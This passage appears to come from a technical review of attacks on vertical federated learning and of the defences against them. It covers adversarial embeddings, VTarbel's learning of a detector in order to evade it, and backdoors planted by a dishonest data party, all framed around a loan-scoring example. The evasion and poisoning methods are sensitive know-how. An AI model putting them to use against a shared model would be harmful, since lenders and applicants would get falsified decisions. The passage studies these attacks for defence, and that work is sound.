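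Retraining the model on the dominating inputs that such a search finds may help. Afterward, the MNIST model resisted 64% of those inputs and the CIFAR-10 model 94%, with almost no change in ordinary accuracy. Pang and colleagues expect that an attacker could still find new ones. Retraining also gives the other party more influence, so that party could become the next attacker. Adversarial training on ordinary adversarial records hardly helped. On Credit, the white-box bounded attack's success rate at the 95% threshold rose from 88% to 96%.

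Another approach, from *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (2025), checks whether a party computed its embedding honestly. The party requesting the prediction validates embeddings with the help of a protected area of the other party's computer. It may not have time to validate every result. If it reliably checks a random 1% of them, a company that tampers with one prediction has a 99% chance of escaping detection, while a company that tampers with 300 has a 5% chance. Random checks would therefore do more to deter a company that wants a larger share of the rewards than one that wants a single loan approved. The checks also work only if the protected software receives the company's original records, because a correct calculation on falsified columns still produces a dominating embedding.

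### An attack that needs no queries

Liu and Jiang removed the need for helpers and queries in *Generic Adversarial Attack Framework Against Vertical Federated Learning* (IJCAI 2025). Their attacker uses labelled images from a different source, such as product photographs when the joint model works on webcam pictures, and never sees the other party's inputs or the joint model's predictions. The images must include examples of the class that the attacker wants the model to predict.

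The attacker first trains a substitute for the label holder's part of the model. This training adapts what the substitute learns from the labelled images to the attacker's own unlabelled ones, and adjusts the substitute until its gradients resemble those the label holder sent during joint training. The attacker then makes stand-ins for the other party's inputs by emphasising the parts of each labelled image that matter most for its classification. Finally, the attacker runs a search much like Pang and colleagues' against the substitute and submits the result to the real system.

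The attack produced the chosen label in 89 to 96% of cases on three image datasets, compared with 93 to 99.9% for an attacker with real data from the other party. A version of Pang and colleagues' attack reached 63 to 64%, but Liu and Jiang had replaced its real data with outside images and removed its queries, so this result is weak evidence of how well the original works. The success rates also measure different things, because Liu and Jiang count individual predictions, whereas Pang and colleagues count an input as successful only if it overrides at least 95% of the other party's records.

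Liu and Jiang tested three defences, all of which alter the gradients that the label holder sends during training. Sending only the largest gradients hardly affected the attack, and adding noise worked only in large amounts. The third defence, which sent a small, noisy selection of gradients, stopped the attack at its strictest setting, but the model's accuracy on normal images fell to 61%, compared with about 92% in the paper's experiments with more parties and no defence. None of the three defences examines the embeddings that arrive for scoring, so the study doesn't show whether an outlier test would have caught the attack.

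## A label holder that screens embeddings, and an attacker that learns the screen

Liu and Jiang's attack never had to pass a test on the embeddings it sent. Tan and colleagues added such a test in *VTarbel* (July 2025, revised January 2026). They ran Pang and colleagues' dominating inputs and three other published attacks against it, and the test stopped many of them. They then designed their own attack, also called VTarbel, in which a feature party behaves honestly for a while, learns roughly which embeddings pass, and crafts its remaining records accordingly.

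### How the label holder screens

The label holder combines the embeddings from all parties into one vector $E$, by adding them or placing them end to end, and computes a prediction from it. Before releasing the prediction, the label holder compares $E$ with training embeddings that have the predicted label. For example, if the model predicts that an applicant will repay, the bank compares the applicant with earlier ones who repaid. If $E$ looks too unusual, all parties receive a rejection notice instead of the prediction.

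Tan and colleagues tried two versions of the test. The first is a kernel density estimate $\hat p_c$ for each class $c$, built from that class's training embeddings. In its standard form, the score is

$$s_c(E)=-\log\hat p_c(E)$$

so a low density gives a high score, and the label holder rejects $E$ when the score exceeds the threshold. The paper prints the bell curve as $\exp(z^2)$ instead of $\exp(-z^2)$, where $z$ is the distance to a training embedding divided by the bandwidth, and rejects high values of the sum. Remote embeddings would still fail under that rule, but the printed sum is not a density. The second version uses an autoencoder for each class and takes the reconstruction error as the score.

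The threshold is the 95th percentile of the training scores. If new honest records resemble the training data, about 5% of them will fail, but the paper doesn't report a measured false-alarm rate.

The experiments used seven datasets and four types of network in eight combinations, and split the columns evenly between a label holder and one feature party. The paper classes two of the datasets, TabMNIST and TabFMNIST, as tables, but they are images of digits and clothes flattened into rows of 784 pixels. The others contain photographs or text, so no experiment used financial records.

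### What the screen stops

HijackVFL is an attack that Qiu, Zhang and colleagues introduced in *Hijack Vertical Federated Learning Models As One Party* (2024). Its attacker prepares an embedding in advance and sends it in place of the real one. If the attacker can see the model's output probabilities, it raises and lowers one number of the embedding at a time and watches the effect. For the $i$-th number, the estimated gradient is

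$$g_i\approx\frac{\ell(v+h\,e_i)-\ell(v-h\,e_i)}{2h}$$

where $v$ is the embedding, $e_i$ is a step in its $i$-th number, $h$ is the size of the step, and $\ell$ is the gap between the most probable other class and the target. The default budget was 300 rounds of two queries each.

An attacker that cannot see the outputs needs true labels for a small share of the training records, 1% in the experiments. During training, it adds a fixed noise pattern to its embeddings of target-class records, so the model learns to associate the pattern with the target. It then trains a substitute model on its own embeddings and picks a record that the substitute confidently assigns to the target class. It adds the pattern to that record's embedding and strengthens the signal until the substitute's loss falls below a set limit. This search does not constrain the embedding to stay close to honest embeddings.

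Tan and colleagues used the version with labels. Without a screen, the attack produced the target label for 84% of TabFMNIST records. With the autoencoder, its success rate was 0% on all eight combinations of model and data. That is below the roughly 10% of records that get the target label without an attack, because the screen rejected the attacker's embeddings even for records that belonged to the target class.

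The density test did less well. HijackVFL still succeeded in 57% or 58% of cases on CIFAR10, depending on the network, and in 69% on CIFAR100, a version with 100 kinds of object. It succeeded in 22% on TREC, a set of questions sorted by type, and in 7% or less on the other four combinations. Tan and colleagues don't explain why the two tests differ so much. They gave the attacker only four labels per class, whereas Qiu and colleagues had used 50 on CIFAR10, so an attacker with more labels might succeed more often.

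The autoencoder weakened the other attacks by varying amounts. Tan and colleagues tested Pang and colleagues' attack assuming that the attacker knows the label holder's model and raw data. On TabFMNIST, the autoencoder cut the attack's success rate from 98% to 16%. But the rate still reached 75% on CIFAR10 with one network and 83% on IMDB, where half of the reviews already have the target label. On CIFAR100, the attack almost never succeeded.

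An attack that Ying He and colleagues published in 2023 was the hardest of the older attacks to stop. It sends an embedding from the densest part of the target class so that the embedding looks ordinary. Against the autoencoder, it still succeeded in 81% and 84% of cases on CIFAR10. To find that embedding, the attacker needs many labelled examples of the target class, in this case about 500 images.

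The results for LR-BA, an attack by Gu and Bai (2023), are hard to interpret. In a preliminary experiment with the autoencoder, the attack succeeded in 0.04% of cases on CIFAR10 with the VGG13 network, but the main results give 52% for what appears to be the same set-up.

Qiu and colleagues had decided against screening embeddings because encryption may prevent the label holder from reading them during scoring, and because the attacker helps supply any reference data that the label holder regards as clean. Tan and colleagues avoid both problems by assuming that the label holder sees every embedding and that all parties are honest during training.

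### Honest queries first

VTarbel's attacker has its own records for everyone the system will score, and it receives the predicted label or the rejection notice for each. It knows the number of classes but starts with no labels. It cannot see output probabilities or the other party's data, and it doesn't know which kind of detector the label holder uses.

In the first stage, the attacker submits some of these records unaltered. It wants a small set $Q$ that represents its full set $D$ well, so it sorts $D$ into as many clusters as there are classes and takes the same number of records from each. Within a cluster, it prefers the records that most reduce the maximum mean discrepancy between $Q$ and $D$:

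$$\text{gain}(x)=\text{MMD}^2(D,Q)-\text{MMD}^2(D,Q\cup\{x\})$$

A record has a high gain if it resembles many records in $D$ but few of those already in $Q$. The paper's expanded version of this formula appears to have the wrong sign, and taken literally it would choose the least useful records. After each round of queries, the attacker uses the returned labels to improve the clusters. The attacker stops when another round hardly changes the discrepancy. On the datasets with 10,000 test records, the attack took 900 to 1,100 queries.

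The attacker then trains two models on its own computer. One is a substitute for the joint model, made from the attacker's own part of that model and a few new layers that learn to predict the returned labels. The other is a copy of the detector, which learns what is normal for each label from the attacker's honest embeddings.

In the second stage, the attacker alters each remaining record to minimise

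$$\text{CE}\big(f_{\text{sub}}(x),\,t\big)+\lambda\,s_{\text{copy}}(x)$$

The first term, the cross-entropy, is low when the substitute $f_{\text{sub}}$ confidently predicts the target label $t$. The second is the copied detector's score, weighted by $\lambda$. The search takes up to 50 steps and ends early if the next step would push the score over the copied threshold. The attacker then submits the last version that passed.

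### Why a rough copy is enough

The attacker's copy of the detector only has to identify a region that the real detector accepts, so its boundary can be inexact. With 1,000 honest queries and ten classes, the attacker has about 100 embeddings per class. An estimate of the 95th percentile from 100 values usually falls between the 91st and 99th percentiles of honest scores. An attacker who stays well below the estimated threshold can ignore that error.

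In one experiment on CIFAR10, the attacker set its threshold at the 30th percentile while the label holder kept the 95th. The screen rejected almost nothing, and the attack succeeded in 76% of cases, compared with about 90% at the default setting. The wide safety margin lowered the success rate because it made the search stop earlier.

The attacker's copy of the detector doesn't need to use the same method as the original either. When the attacker used a density estimate against an autoencoder, or the reverse, the success rate stayed within about three percentage points of the rate when both used the same method. Both methods are trained on similar honest embeddings, so they largely classify the same ones as typical. Querying more of the test records would have improved the copy, especially going from 10% to 30%, but the attack worked with about 10%. The substitute was about as accurate with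 10% of the records as with all of them.

The copy covers only the attacker's embedding, while the label holder scores the combined one. If the label holder places the two embeddings end to end, the squared distance to a reference record splits into two parts:

$$\|E-E_i\|^2=\|e_A-e_{A,i}\|^2+\|e_B-e_{B,i}\|^2$$

A dishonest payments company controls only the first part, its own embedding $e_A$. The bank's embedding $e_B$ still describes someone who is likely to default, and the test compares it with the embeddings of people who repaid. A joint test could detect this mismatch, as the Mahalanobis distance did for the applicant with high income and low spending. The paper describes the detectors as learning from the feature parties' embeddings but scoring the combined one, so it's unclear whether they used the label holder's own part. If they ignored it, the experiments provide little evidence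 about tests that check whether the two parts fit together.

### How often the attack succeeds

The table gives the percentage of all test records that received the target label, with rejections counted as failures. "Best older attack" is the highest result among the four attacks described above. For CIFAR100, an attempt counts as successful if the target is among the model's five most likely labels.

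| Data and network | No attack, autoencoder | VTarbel, autoencoder | Best older attack, autoencoder | VTarbel, density | Best older attack, density |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabMNIST, MLP3 | 9.3 | 38.8 | 35.3 | 38.4 | 38.6 |
| TabFMNIST, MLP3 | 9.6 | 89.9 | 60.0 | 89.5 | 50.2 |
| CIFAR10, VGG13 | 9.2 | 89.1 | 84.1 | 88.3 | 80.0 |
| CINIC10, VGG13 | 9.2 | 90.4 | 49.6 | 90.3 | 43.5 |
| CIFAR10, ResNet18 | 9.0 | 90.3 | 80.7 | 88.2 | 78.8 |
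| CIFAR100, ResNet18 | 3.3 | 40.8 | 30.0 | 52.6 | 69.2 |
| TREC, DistilBERT | 15.5 | 91.0 | 40.3 | 91.0 | 35.7 |
| IMDB, DistilBERT | 44.6 | 96.1 | 100.0 | 95.8 | 92.0 |

VTarbel did best in 13 of the 16 comparisons, although the older attackers had labels or other information that it lacked. HijackVFL beat it on CIFAR100 under the density test. The attack by Ying He and colleagues beat it on IMDB under the autoencoder test and, by a fraction of a point, on TabMNIST under the density test.

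These rates understate how often a crafted record works, because they include the honest queries. With ResNet18 on CIFAR10, the attacker used 1,000 of its 10,000 records for queries, and only about 90 of those would have received the target label. The overall rate was 90.3%, so about 8,940 of the 9,000 crafted records, or over 99%, must have succeeded. On TREC, nearly all of them must have succeeded, which would explain why the TREC rate is the same for every pairing of detectors. Both calculations include records that already belonged to the target class.

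TabMNIST is the main exception, with a success rate of only about 39% under either test. In another experiment on the same data, the attacker held 60% of the pixels and reached 92%. The larger share probably helped, but those pixels were also selected at random, so they showed a coarse version of the whole digit, whereas a block of consecutive pixels shows only part of it. Success fell as the attacker's share of the columns shrank or the number of parties grew.

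### Which parts of the attack matter

When the attacker skipped the honest queries, it succeeded in 0% of cases on all four combinations tested. This doesn't show how much the copied detector contributes, because the substitute was also untrained in that version and made random predictions. No variant removed only the penalty for a high outlier score.

In another variant, the attacker crafted no data in the second stage and instead resubmitted its own data from honest records that had already received the target label. This data is ordinary, and it succeeded in 36 to 73% of cases, so the optimisation added 18 to 54 percentage points to the success rate.

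The attack also worked when the attacker chose its honest queries at random, with success rates of 64 to 82%. This version may be closer to practice. In the systems that *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* describes, the label holder decides which records to score, so a feature party couldn't pick its queries.

In a two-class test, the version with random queries almost never succeeded when fewer than one record in six had the target label, whereas the full attack still reached about 92% at a ratio of one to eight. A dishonest payments company would usually want the common label, because most borrowers repay, so random queries would give it plenty of examples.

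Small differences between variants may be due to chance. With ResNet18 on CIFAR10, making 300 more honest queries than VTarbel chose reduced the success rate from 90% to 76%. Tan and colleagues attribute such drops to having fewer records left to attack, but 300 records are only 3% of the test set. Variation between runs may account for much of the remaining drop.

### Stricter thresholds and coarser embeddings

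A stricter threshold stops more crafted records. When the label holder lowered its threshold to the 30th percentile and the attacker kept its copy at the 95th, the attack's success rate fell to 29%. When the attacker also moved to the 30th percentile, the success rate rose to 62%. But a threshold at the 30th percentile rejects about 70% of honest records, so no lender could use it.

A threshold this strict would also deprive the attacker of labels by rejecting about 700 of its 1,000 honest queries. The experiment may not have included this effect. Tan and colleagues state that the threshold doesn't affect the first stage, and they report an overall rejection rate of 0.72% with both thresholds at the 30th percentile, although the honest queries alone should have produced about 7%.

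Honest records can also look unusual. *Is the Trigger Essential?* (2026), which presents a backdoor attack on vertical systems, points out that training and scoring data may be distributed differently and that some distinctive honest records naturally fall outside the expected range. It also reports that tests based on embedding size don't stop its attack on complex datasets.

The label holder can instead reduce the detail in the embeddings it receives. Rounding them hardly affected VTarbel, and adding noise reduced the model's accuracy along with the attack's success. Keeping only the largest numbers in each embedding worked better. On TabFMNIST, keeping the largest 10% reduced the attack's success rate to 48%, with model accuracy at 88%, three percentage points lower than when the label holder kept 90%. On CIFAR10, where keeping 10% meant keeping one number out of ten, the success rate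 fell to 7%, but accuracy fell from 92% to 78%. Tan and colleagues didn't test an attacker who knew about the compression and concentrated the attack in the numbers it keeps.

Qiu and colleagues tried rescaling every embedding to a standard size, which blocks attacks that rely on very large values. On company bankruptcy records, where the attacker held 10% of the columns, rescaling reduced HijackVFL's success rate from over 99% to 30%. It did little once the attacker held more than half of the columns.

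### Withholding rejections and predictions

The label holder might keep rejections secret to avoid telling the attacker which embeddings failed. This would hardly affect VTarbel, in which the attacker ignores rejected queries and learns from the labels of accepted ones. The attacker builds even its copy of the detector mostly from its own honest embeddings, and needs the labels only to sort them by class.

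Withholding the predictions as well would remove those labels. A payments company that only supplies data may not need to know whether the bank approved a loan, although it might find out anyway when the money reaches the applicant's account. It could also have learned some labels during training, because the gradients a feature party receives can reveal them.

Tan and colleagues didn't test either restriction. The closest evidence comes from HijackVFL, an attack that weakened when the attacker couldn't see outputs but still worked well if the attacker held more than half of the columns, or about 30% of them in two-class tasks. The attacker had labels for 1% of the training data and didn't face an outlier test. Withholding predictions should therefore make an attack harder to prepare, but it is unknown how much this would help a system that screens embeddings.

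### Checking the computation

The random checks in protected hardware mentioned in the previous section are part of an audit called VeFIA. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* proposes this audit because an embedding can look normal even when the party that sent it has tampered with its data or model. The paper demonstrates this with VeFIT, an attack that tries to make predictions wrong without aiming for a particular label.

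VeFIT's attacker trains a substitute for the label holder's model, using labels for 10% of the training data. It then finds one fixed change to its data and one to its part of the model that together minimise

$$\lambda_1\,\|\hat h-h\|+\lambda_2\big[-\log\big(1-p(y\mid\hat h)\big)\big]$$

Here $h$ is the honest embedding, $\hat h$ the altered one, and $p(y\mid\hat h)$ the probability that the substitute assigns to the correct label. The first term keeps the altered embedding close to the honest one, and the second makes the correct label less likely. Since the same changes work for every record, the attacker doesn't need to search for new ones during scoring.

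On four datasets, VeFIT reduced accuracy by an average of 34 percentage points. On credit card fraud, accuracy fell from 98% to 49%, no better than guessing between two labels. Three published detectors, designed to find poisoned training data, caught an average of only 29% of the altered embeddings. Half of all records were crafted, and among the records the detectors flagged, the share was only about 53%. These averages imply that the detectors also rejected about 26% of honest records. The study did not test the density estimate or the autoencoder that Tan and colleagues used.

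VeFIA runs its checks with help from an outside coordinator, and the feature party doesn't know which records the label holder has selected. If $m$ of $N$ predictions involve tampering and the label holder audits $q$ of them, the chance of finding at least one is

$$1-\binom{N-m}{q}\Big/\binom{N}{q}$$

According to the paper, detection is 99.99% certain once tampering affects more than 5.4% of predictions, but this figure averages very different cases. The model for bank marketing records is small and runs quickly in the protected area, so the system could audit 34% of predictions without causing delays. At that rate, by the formula, 22 tampered predictions out of about 22,000 are enough for 99.99% certainty. With a larger network on CIFAR10, the system could audit only 0.35% of predictions, and the same certainty requires about 2,400 tampered predictions out of 15,000.

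VTarbel crafted about 90% of the records in its experiments, so even the CIFAR10 audit would almost certainly expose it. But a single falsified loan application would have a 66% chance of escaping even if 34% of predictions were audited.

VTarbel can also use falsified input columns. To catch these, VeFIA also stores a digital fingerprint of the feature party's data before the parties match their customers. When the model scores the data, VeFIA checks that they haven't changed. This suits data that stay fixed, but a payments company's spending figures change every month, and the company could falsify a new figure before the system fingerprints it.

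The audit also depends on secure hardware and on a coordinator who doesn't collude with the feature party. Ordinary and protected processors can round numbers slightly differently. This could make an unaltered result look altered, although the experiments produced no false alarms.

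## Poisoned training records when each party holds different columns

The attacker in VTarbel behaves honestly until training ends, so the label holder's reference embeddings are clean. A feature party that cheats during training can plant a backdoor in the joint model. Its own data may look normal throughout, so several defences check whether one party's data is consistent with another's.

### How a feature party plants a backdoor

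Suppose the payments company wants the model to approve certain future applicants. The bank keeps the labels, so the company can't relabel a defaulter as someone who repaid. Instead, like HijackVFL's attacker, it adds a fixed pattern to its embeddings for training records already labelled as repaid. The model then links the pattern with repayment, so the company can later add it to a favoured applicant's embedding and get an approval even if the bank's columns point to default.

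Cho, Han and colleagues (2024), in *VFLIP*, describe two such attacks from 2023. VILLAIN picks the positions in the embedding that vary most, takes their average standard deviation $\sigma$, and adds

$$\gamma\,(\sigma,\sigma,-\sigma,-\sigma,\dots)$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the pattern. Beforehand, the attacker raises its own learning rate, so that the label holder's part of the model relies more on its embeddings. BadVFL (a name that two attacks share) puts the pattern in the raw columns. For records with the target label, it first replaces the attacker's data with data from other classes, which strengthens the link between the pattern and the label.

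In VILLAIN's training records, the pattern always appears with bank data from people who repaid. At scoring time, it appears with bank data from someone likely to default, a combination that never occurred in training. Checking the parties' data against each other is therefore most likely to detect the attack at scoring time. By contrast, BadVFL's replaced data already conflict with the other parties' data during training.

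### Predicting one party's data from another's

*VFedAD* (Lai, Wang and colleagues, 2023) screens the data before joint training begins. Each party runs its columns through an encoder and sends the resulting representation to a server. Contrastive learning makes the parties' representations of the same record more alike than those of different records. The system also learns to predict one party's representation from another's, so the encoders tend to drop details that only one party has.

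If $z_i^k$ is party $k$'s representation of record $i$, $z_i$ is all of them placed end to end, and $g_k$ predicts the next party's representation, the score is

$$S(i)=\sum_{j\in N_5(i)}\|z_i-z_j\|^2+\sum_{k=1}^{M}\|z_i^{k+1}-g_k(z_i^k)\|^2$$

The first sum measures the record's distance to its five nearest neighbours. The second measures how badly the parties predict one another, with the last of the $M$ parties predicting the first. The second sum would be large for the applicant described earlier, who has high income and very low spending.

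Lai and colleagues poisoned some of a party's data by replacing it with noise, assigning it to the wrong records, or altering it to follow a distribution chosen by the attacker. None of these attacks plants a backdoor. On three image datasets with 210 to 1,474 records and five or six parties, detection had a ROC-AUC between 0.91 and 0.97 and an F1 between 0.79 and 0.86. On the smallest dataset, poisoning 15% of the records reduced one joint model's accuracy from 94.3% to 80.7%, and removing the 15% with the highest outlier scores raised it to 90.0%.

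An operator wouldn't know that 15% was the right share to remove. The paper doesn't report a false-alarm rate, but if the F1 of 0.83 on Caltech-7 comes from removing exactly as many records as were poisoned (15%), the test rejected about 3% of honest records. The weight that balances the two training aims ranged from 1 to 100 across datasets, and it is unclear how an operator would choose it without records known to be poisoned.

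Lai and colleagues prove that their three kinds of corruption reduce mutual information, a measure of how much one party's data reveal about another's. The proof assumes that each party's honest data reveal the record's class, and it doesn't extend to VILLAIN. If an attacker marks half of the records in one class, both the marked and unmarked records still reveal that class, so the mutual information stays the same. An attacker could also send honest representations during the screening and start poisoning afterwards.

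### A vote on each party's embedding

VFLIP, the defence that Cho and colleagues propose, works at scoring time. After joint training, the label holder takes the embeddings from the last pass over the training data and trains an autoencoder to fill in one party's embedding from the others'. For each new record, it predicts party $i$'s embedding $h_i$ from party $j$'s alone and computes

$$s_{j\to i}=\|\hat h_{j\to i}-h_i\|$$

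If this error is more than 2 standard deviations above party $i$'s average in training (2.5 on one dataset), it counts as a vote against party $i$. The label holder removes a party's embedding if the number of votes against that party is more than half the number of parties. The autoencoder then rebuilds all the embeddings from those that remain, and the model makes its prediction from the rebuilt versions. This happens even when no embedding has been removed, so the rebuilding can also change predictions for honest records.

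The table shows results with four parties, one of which is an attacker that knows the labels of its training records.

| Dataset | Attack | Attack success, no defence → VFLIP | Accuracy, no defence → VFLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | BadVFL | 97.5 → 5.5 | 76.9 → 75.5 |
| CIFAR10 | VILLAIN | 99.8 → 2.8 | 75.5 → 73.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | BadVFL | 100.0 → 12.5 | 82.8 → 79.9 |
| NUS-WIDE | VILLAIN | 100.0 → 6.3 | 82.4 → 80.5 |
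| Bank Marketing | BadVFL | 92.1 → 12.5 | 93.5 → 91.8 |
| Bank Marketing | VILLAIN | 100.0 → 9.4 | 93.7 → 90.9 |

On two more image datasets, the attacks still succeeded less than 5% of the time. With eight parties, three of them colluding attackers, VFLIP lowered accuracy by 2 to 4 percentage points, and the attacks still succeeded about 17% of the time on the bank records. VFLIP needs five votes to remove an embedding in this setting, and only five parties were honest. If the attackers' patterns predict one another well, all five honest embeddings must count against an attacker's embedding to remove it.

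### Comparing short binary codes

*HashVFL* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022), an earlier paper from the HijackVFL group, proposes a system that makes parties' embeddings directly comparable, though its main purpose is to stop one party from reconstructing another's data. Each party reduces its embedding to a short code of +1s and −1s, and training pushes every party's code for a record towards a code fixed in advance for that record's class. Honest parties' codes should therefore agree. The label holder can count the positions where two codes differ (their Hamming distance), and the paper suggests that a distance of more than half the code's length may indicate cheating.

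Qiu and colleagues didn't test this rule on poisoned data. They gave one party the correct code for a class, tried all 16 possible 4-bit codes for the other party, and noted which ones made the prediction wrong. On CIFAR10, the codes that left the prediction correct differed from the correct code in 1.59 positions on average, and those that made it wrong differed in 2.27. The rule rejects only codes that differ in 3 or 4 positions, so a substantial share of the harmful codes must pass. For two of the ten classes, the harmful codes were closer to the correct code, on average, than the harmless ones.

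Four bits are too few for ten classes because any ten different 4-bit codes include at least two that differ in only one bit, as the codes for classes 1 and 5 did in the experiment. An attacker can change that bit to turn one class's code into the other's. Longer codes only partly solve this. If the class codes are random and 16 bits long, any given pair differs in more than half of its bits only 40% of the time.

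Reducing embeddings to 4-bit codes lowered accuracy on clean data from 76.2% to 70.8% on CIFAR10. On company bankruptcy records, accuracy rose from 50.3% to 69.3%, but the classes were balanced, so the model without codes, which received a single number from each party, was at about chance level. The paper gives no detection rate or false-alarm rate for the distance rule.

### Two defences that don't compare parties

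*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* (Chen, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) presents UBD, which measures distance, but only between records of the same class. For each class, the label holder takes the training records whose labels match the model's predictions (the "label consistency" of the title) and divides their embeddings into two clusters with K-means. It treats the smaller cluster as poisoned and estimates the attacker's pattern as that cluster's average embedding minus the average for clean records in the class. It then adds this estimate to clean records from other classes. The class to which the model assigns the most of these altered records is probably the attacker's target, and the label holder retrains its own part of the model to ignore the pattern.

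With two parties and a clean validation set equal to 5% of the training data, UBD reduced VILLAIN's success rate from nearly 100% to below 6% on four datasets. Accuracy fell by at most 3.5 percentage points. The clustering was less reliable. On CINIC-10, it flagged 53% of VILLAIN's poisoned records and 44% of the clean ones, yet the attack's success rate fell to 5.7%. Retraining on clean data may therefore account for much of the benefit. An attacker who poisons more than half of the target class could also make the clean cluster the smaller one.

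*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) reverses the usual outlier test by looking for embeddings that are too close together. Some attackers replace their embeddings for target-class records with a single pattern plus a little noise. Late in training, the label holder groups each party's embeddings by label, looks for clusters within a set distance, and gives random labels to the records in the largest cluster. Near-copies passed the nearest-neighbour filter in Koh and colleagues' study, but FILTER would detect them. Honest customers with identical values in a small table would also produce identical embeddings, so FILTER might relabel some of their records.

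VILLAIN adds its pattern to embeddings that already differ, so the poisoned embeddings cluster less tightly. FILTER's second test therefore compares losses. The label holder trains another copy of its part of the model, starting with the records that the original fits worst, which are less likely to be poisoned. It suspects records that the original fits easily but the copy doesn't. Neither test compares one party's data with another's. Hu and colleagues report that FILTER reduced attack success to roughly the level of random guessing, with little loss of accuracy, on five datasets and against four attacks.

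### What each side is assumed to know

The attackers in these evaluations know some of the labels. Hu and colleagues assume the attacker knows enough labels to link the pattern to the target, and some of Cho and colleagues' attackers know the label of every training record. In their August 2026 assessment, Zhao and colleagues reject such assumptions as unrealistic.

That objection is weaker for the loan example. A payments company that helps score applicants probably knows what the scores are for, and it may know a few customers who repaid. It would still have to infer the other labels. Zhao and colleagues found that the gradients an attacker receives reveal labels only early in training, while the attacker's embeddings become informative only later. In a test of one attack, lowering the quality of the inferred labels by 20% could reduce the attack's success rate by more than 25%.

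Zhao and colleagues also assume that the defender has no embeddings known to be clean and doesn't know how many attackers or target classes there are. They conclude that none of the four specialised defences they reviewed, including VFLIP and UBD, is practical under these conditions. VFLIP depends on clean embeddings indirectly. Cho and colleagues train its autoencoder on data that include poison, which works as long as the poison's pattern rarely appears alongside other parties' data from non-target classes.

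### Results on naturally divided data

Many of the experiments above cut images into pieces to imitate data held by separate companies. Zhao and colleagues instead built a benchmark, BVBench, from five datasets whose columns divide more naturally, such as readings from different sensors. They trained every system with nearly the same settings and gave the attackers the labels they needed.

Under these conditions, some attacks stopped working. VILLAIN succeeded in almost 100% of cases on CIFAR10 in experiments by Cho and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues, but in only 10% of cases in BVBench. BackSplitVFL, Ying He and colleagues' hard-to-stop attack from the previous section, still succeeded in 72 to 100% of cases on the five realistic datasets. Attacks generally worked best when the target was the most common class, such as repayment in the loan example.

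In BVBench, a model without a backdoor has an average success rate of 10% on a ten-class dataset, because the benchmark includes records that already belong to the target class and averages over all targets. Such a model gives each record one label, so each record counts as a success for exactly one of the ten targets. Compared with this baseline, VILLAIN's result on CIFAR10 means that the attack had no effect.

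The next table shows averages over nine attacks and all target classes. Each cell gives attack success followed by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for all classes, which counts rare classes as much as common ones.

| Dataset | Parties | Attack success without a backdoor | No defence | VFLIP | UBD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 16 | 25.0 | 37.3 / 63.7 | 30.6 / 18.7 | 36.3 / 66.1 |
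| KUHAR | 2 | 5.6 | 20.5 / 62.8 | 6.2 / 0.3 | 21.5 / 50.6 |
| PTB-XL | 3 | 20.0 | 49.5 / 41.9 | 24.4 / 5.1 | 50.0 / 39.5 |
| Vehicle | 2 | 33.3 | 73.7 / 83.7 | 33.6 / 22.4 | 72.1 / 83.1 |
| NUSWIDE | 5 | 50.0 | 82.8 / 78.1 | 50.0 / 41.9 | 72.5 / 76.9 |

UBD hardly affected the attacks except on NUSWIDE. VFLIP brought attack success close to the baseline, but apparently by making the model useless. On NUSWIDE, macro-F1 was 41.94 on both clean and attacked records, and attack success was exactly 50%. A model that gives every record the same label would produce these figures. The attack success rates on other datasets also fit this explanation. For instance, the 30.56% on Satellite equals 11 of the 36 combinations of nine attacks and four target classes, as would happen if the model gave every record the attacker's label in just 11 of them.

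The autoencoder may have failed because the parties' columns in these datasets predict one another poorly, but Zhao and colleagues didn't measure this. They also reused settings chosen for CIFAR10, which may explain the failure equally well. VFLIP still detected attacked records well on Vehicle, though not on PTB-XL. On data like Vehicle's, a label holder might do better to reject suspicious records than to rebuild their embeddings.

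A much simpler test separated the successful attacks almost perfectly from honest data. It takes the largest absolute value $r$ in a party's embedding and compares it with that party's training embeddings:

$$S=\min\big(1,\;2\,(1-\text{CDF}(r))\big)$$

$\text{CDF}(r)$ is the share of training embeddings whose largest value is no greater than $r$. An embedding whose largest value exceeds that of 99% of them scores 0.02, and low scores are suspicious. The ROC-AUC approached 1.0 for attacks with high success rates and fell to 0.6–0.7 for attacks that succeeded less than 20% of the time.

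This test checks each party separately, without comparing parties. But none of the attacks was designed to pass it. BackSplitVFL caps its values at the largest in clean embeddings, which still leaves them far outside the usual range. An attacker who knew about the test could aim for the 90th percentile instead, though the pattern would probably be weaker.

### Where checks between parties break down

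With only two parties, VFLIP's published rule can't flag either party's embedding, because it requires more than one vote against an embedding and only one other party can vote. This is an inference from the formula, as Cho and colleagues tested only four and eight parties. Zhao and colleagues report detection results for Vehicle, which has two parties, so they presumably changed the rule. A bank could adapt the rule by trusting its own embedding and treating any large mismatch as evidence against the payments company. Having more parties doesn't guarantee protection either. When Zhao and colleagues let two attackers on NUSWIDE pursue the same target, the defences they tested gave only marginal protection.

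Poisoned records are also harder to detect when the parties' columns predict each other weakly. In the earlier calculation for a company that reports high spending for every applicant, a joint test rejected most of the applications at a correlation of 0.9 but accepted nearly all of them at 0.3. None of the studies measured how detection changes with the strength of this relation. Lai and colleagues' real datasets favour detection in this respect, because each party holds a different numerical description of the same picture.

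A weak relation between the two companies' columns can also raise the false-alarm rate. Suppose that for 30% of honest applicants, the payments company's columns indicate the wrong class while the bank's indicate the right one, and that the codes for the two classes differ in more than half of their positions. HashVFL's distance rule would reject those 30%. The check works best when the two companies' data contain largely the same information, but the bank presumably works with the payments company because that company's data add something new.

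When an attacker holds most of the informative columns, the other parties have too little information to predict or replace its embedding. Even if the label holder removes the right embedding, the rebuilt version may not support a correct decision. This is also an inference. Qiu and colleagues varied each party's share of the columns but measured only accuracy, and Zhao and colleagues varied the attacker's share of the model's inputs from 50% to about 6% but measured only attack success.

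Cho and colleagues tested an attacker who tries to make the pattern look normal to the autoencoder. In the last pass over the training data, this attacker also adds the pattern to some records from other classes, so the autoencoder learns to expect it there. This also weakens the link the model learns between the pattern and the target label. As the attacker poisoned more of these records, the attack succeeded slightly more often against VFLIP but much less often when there was no defence.

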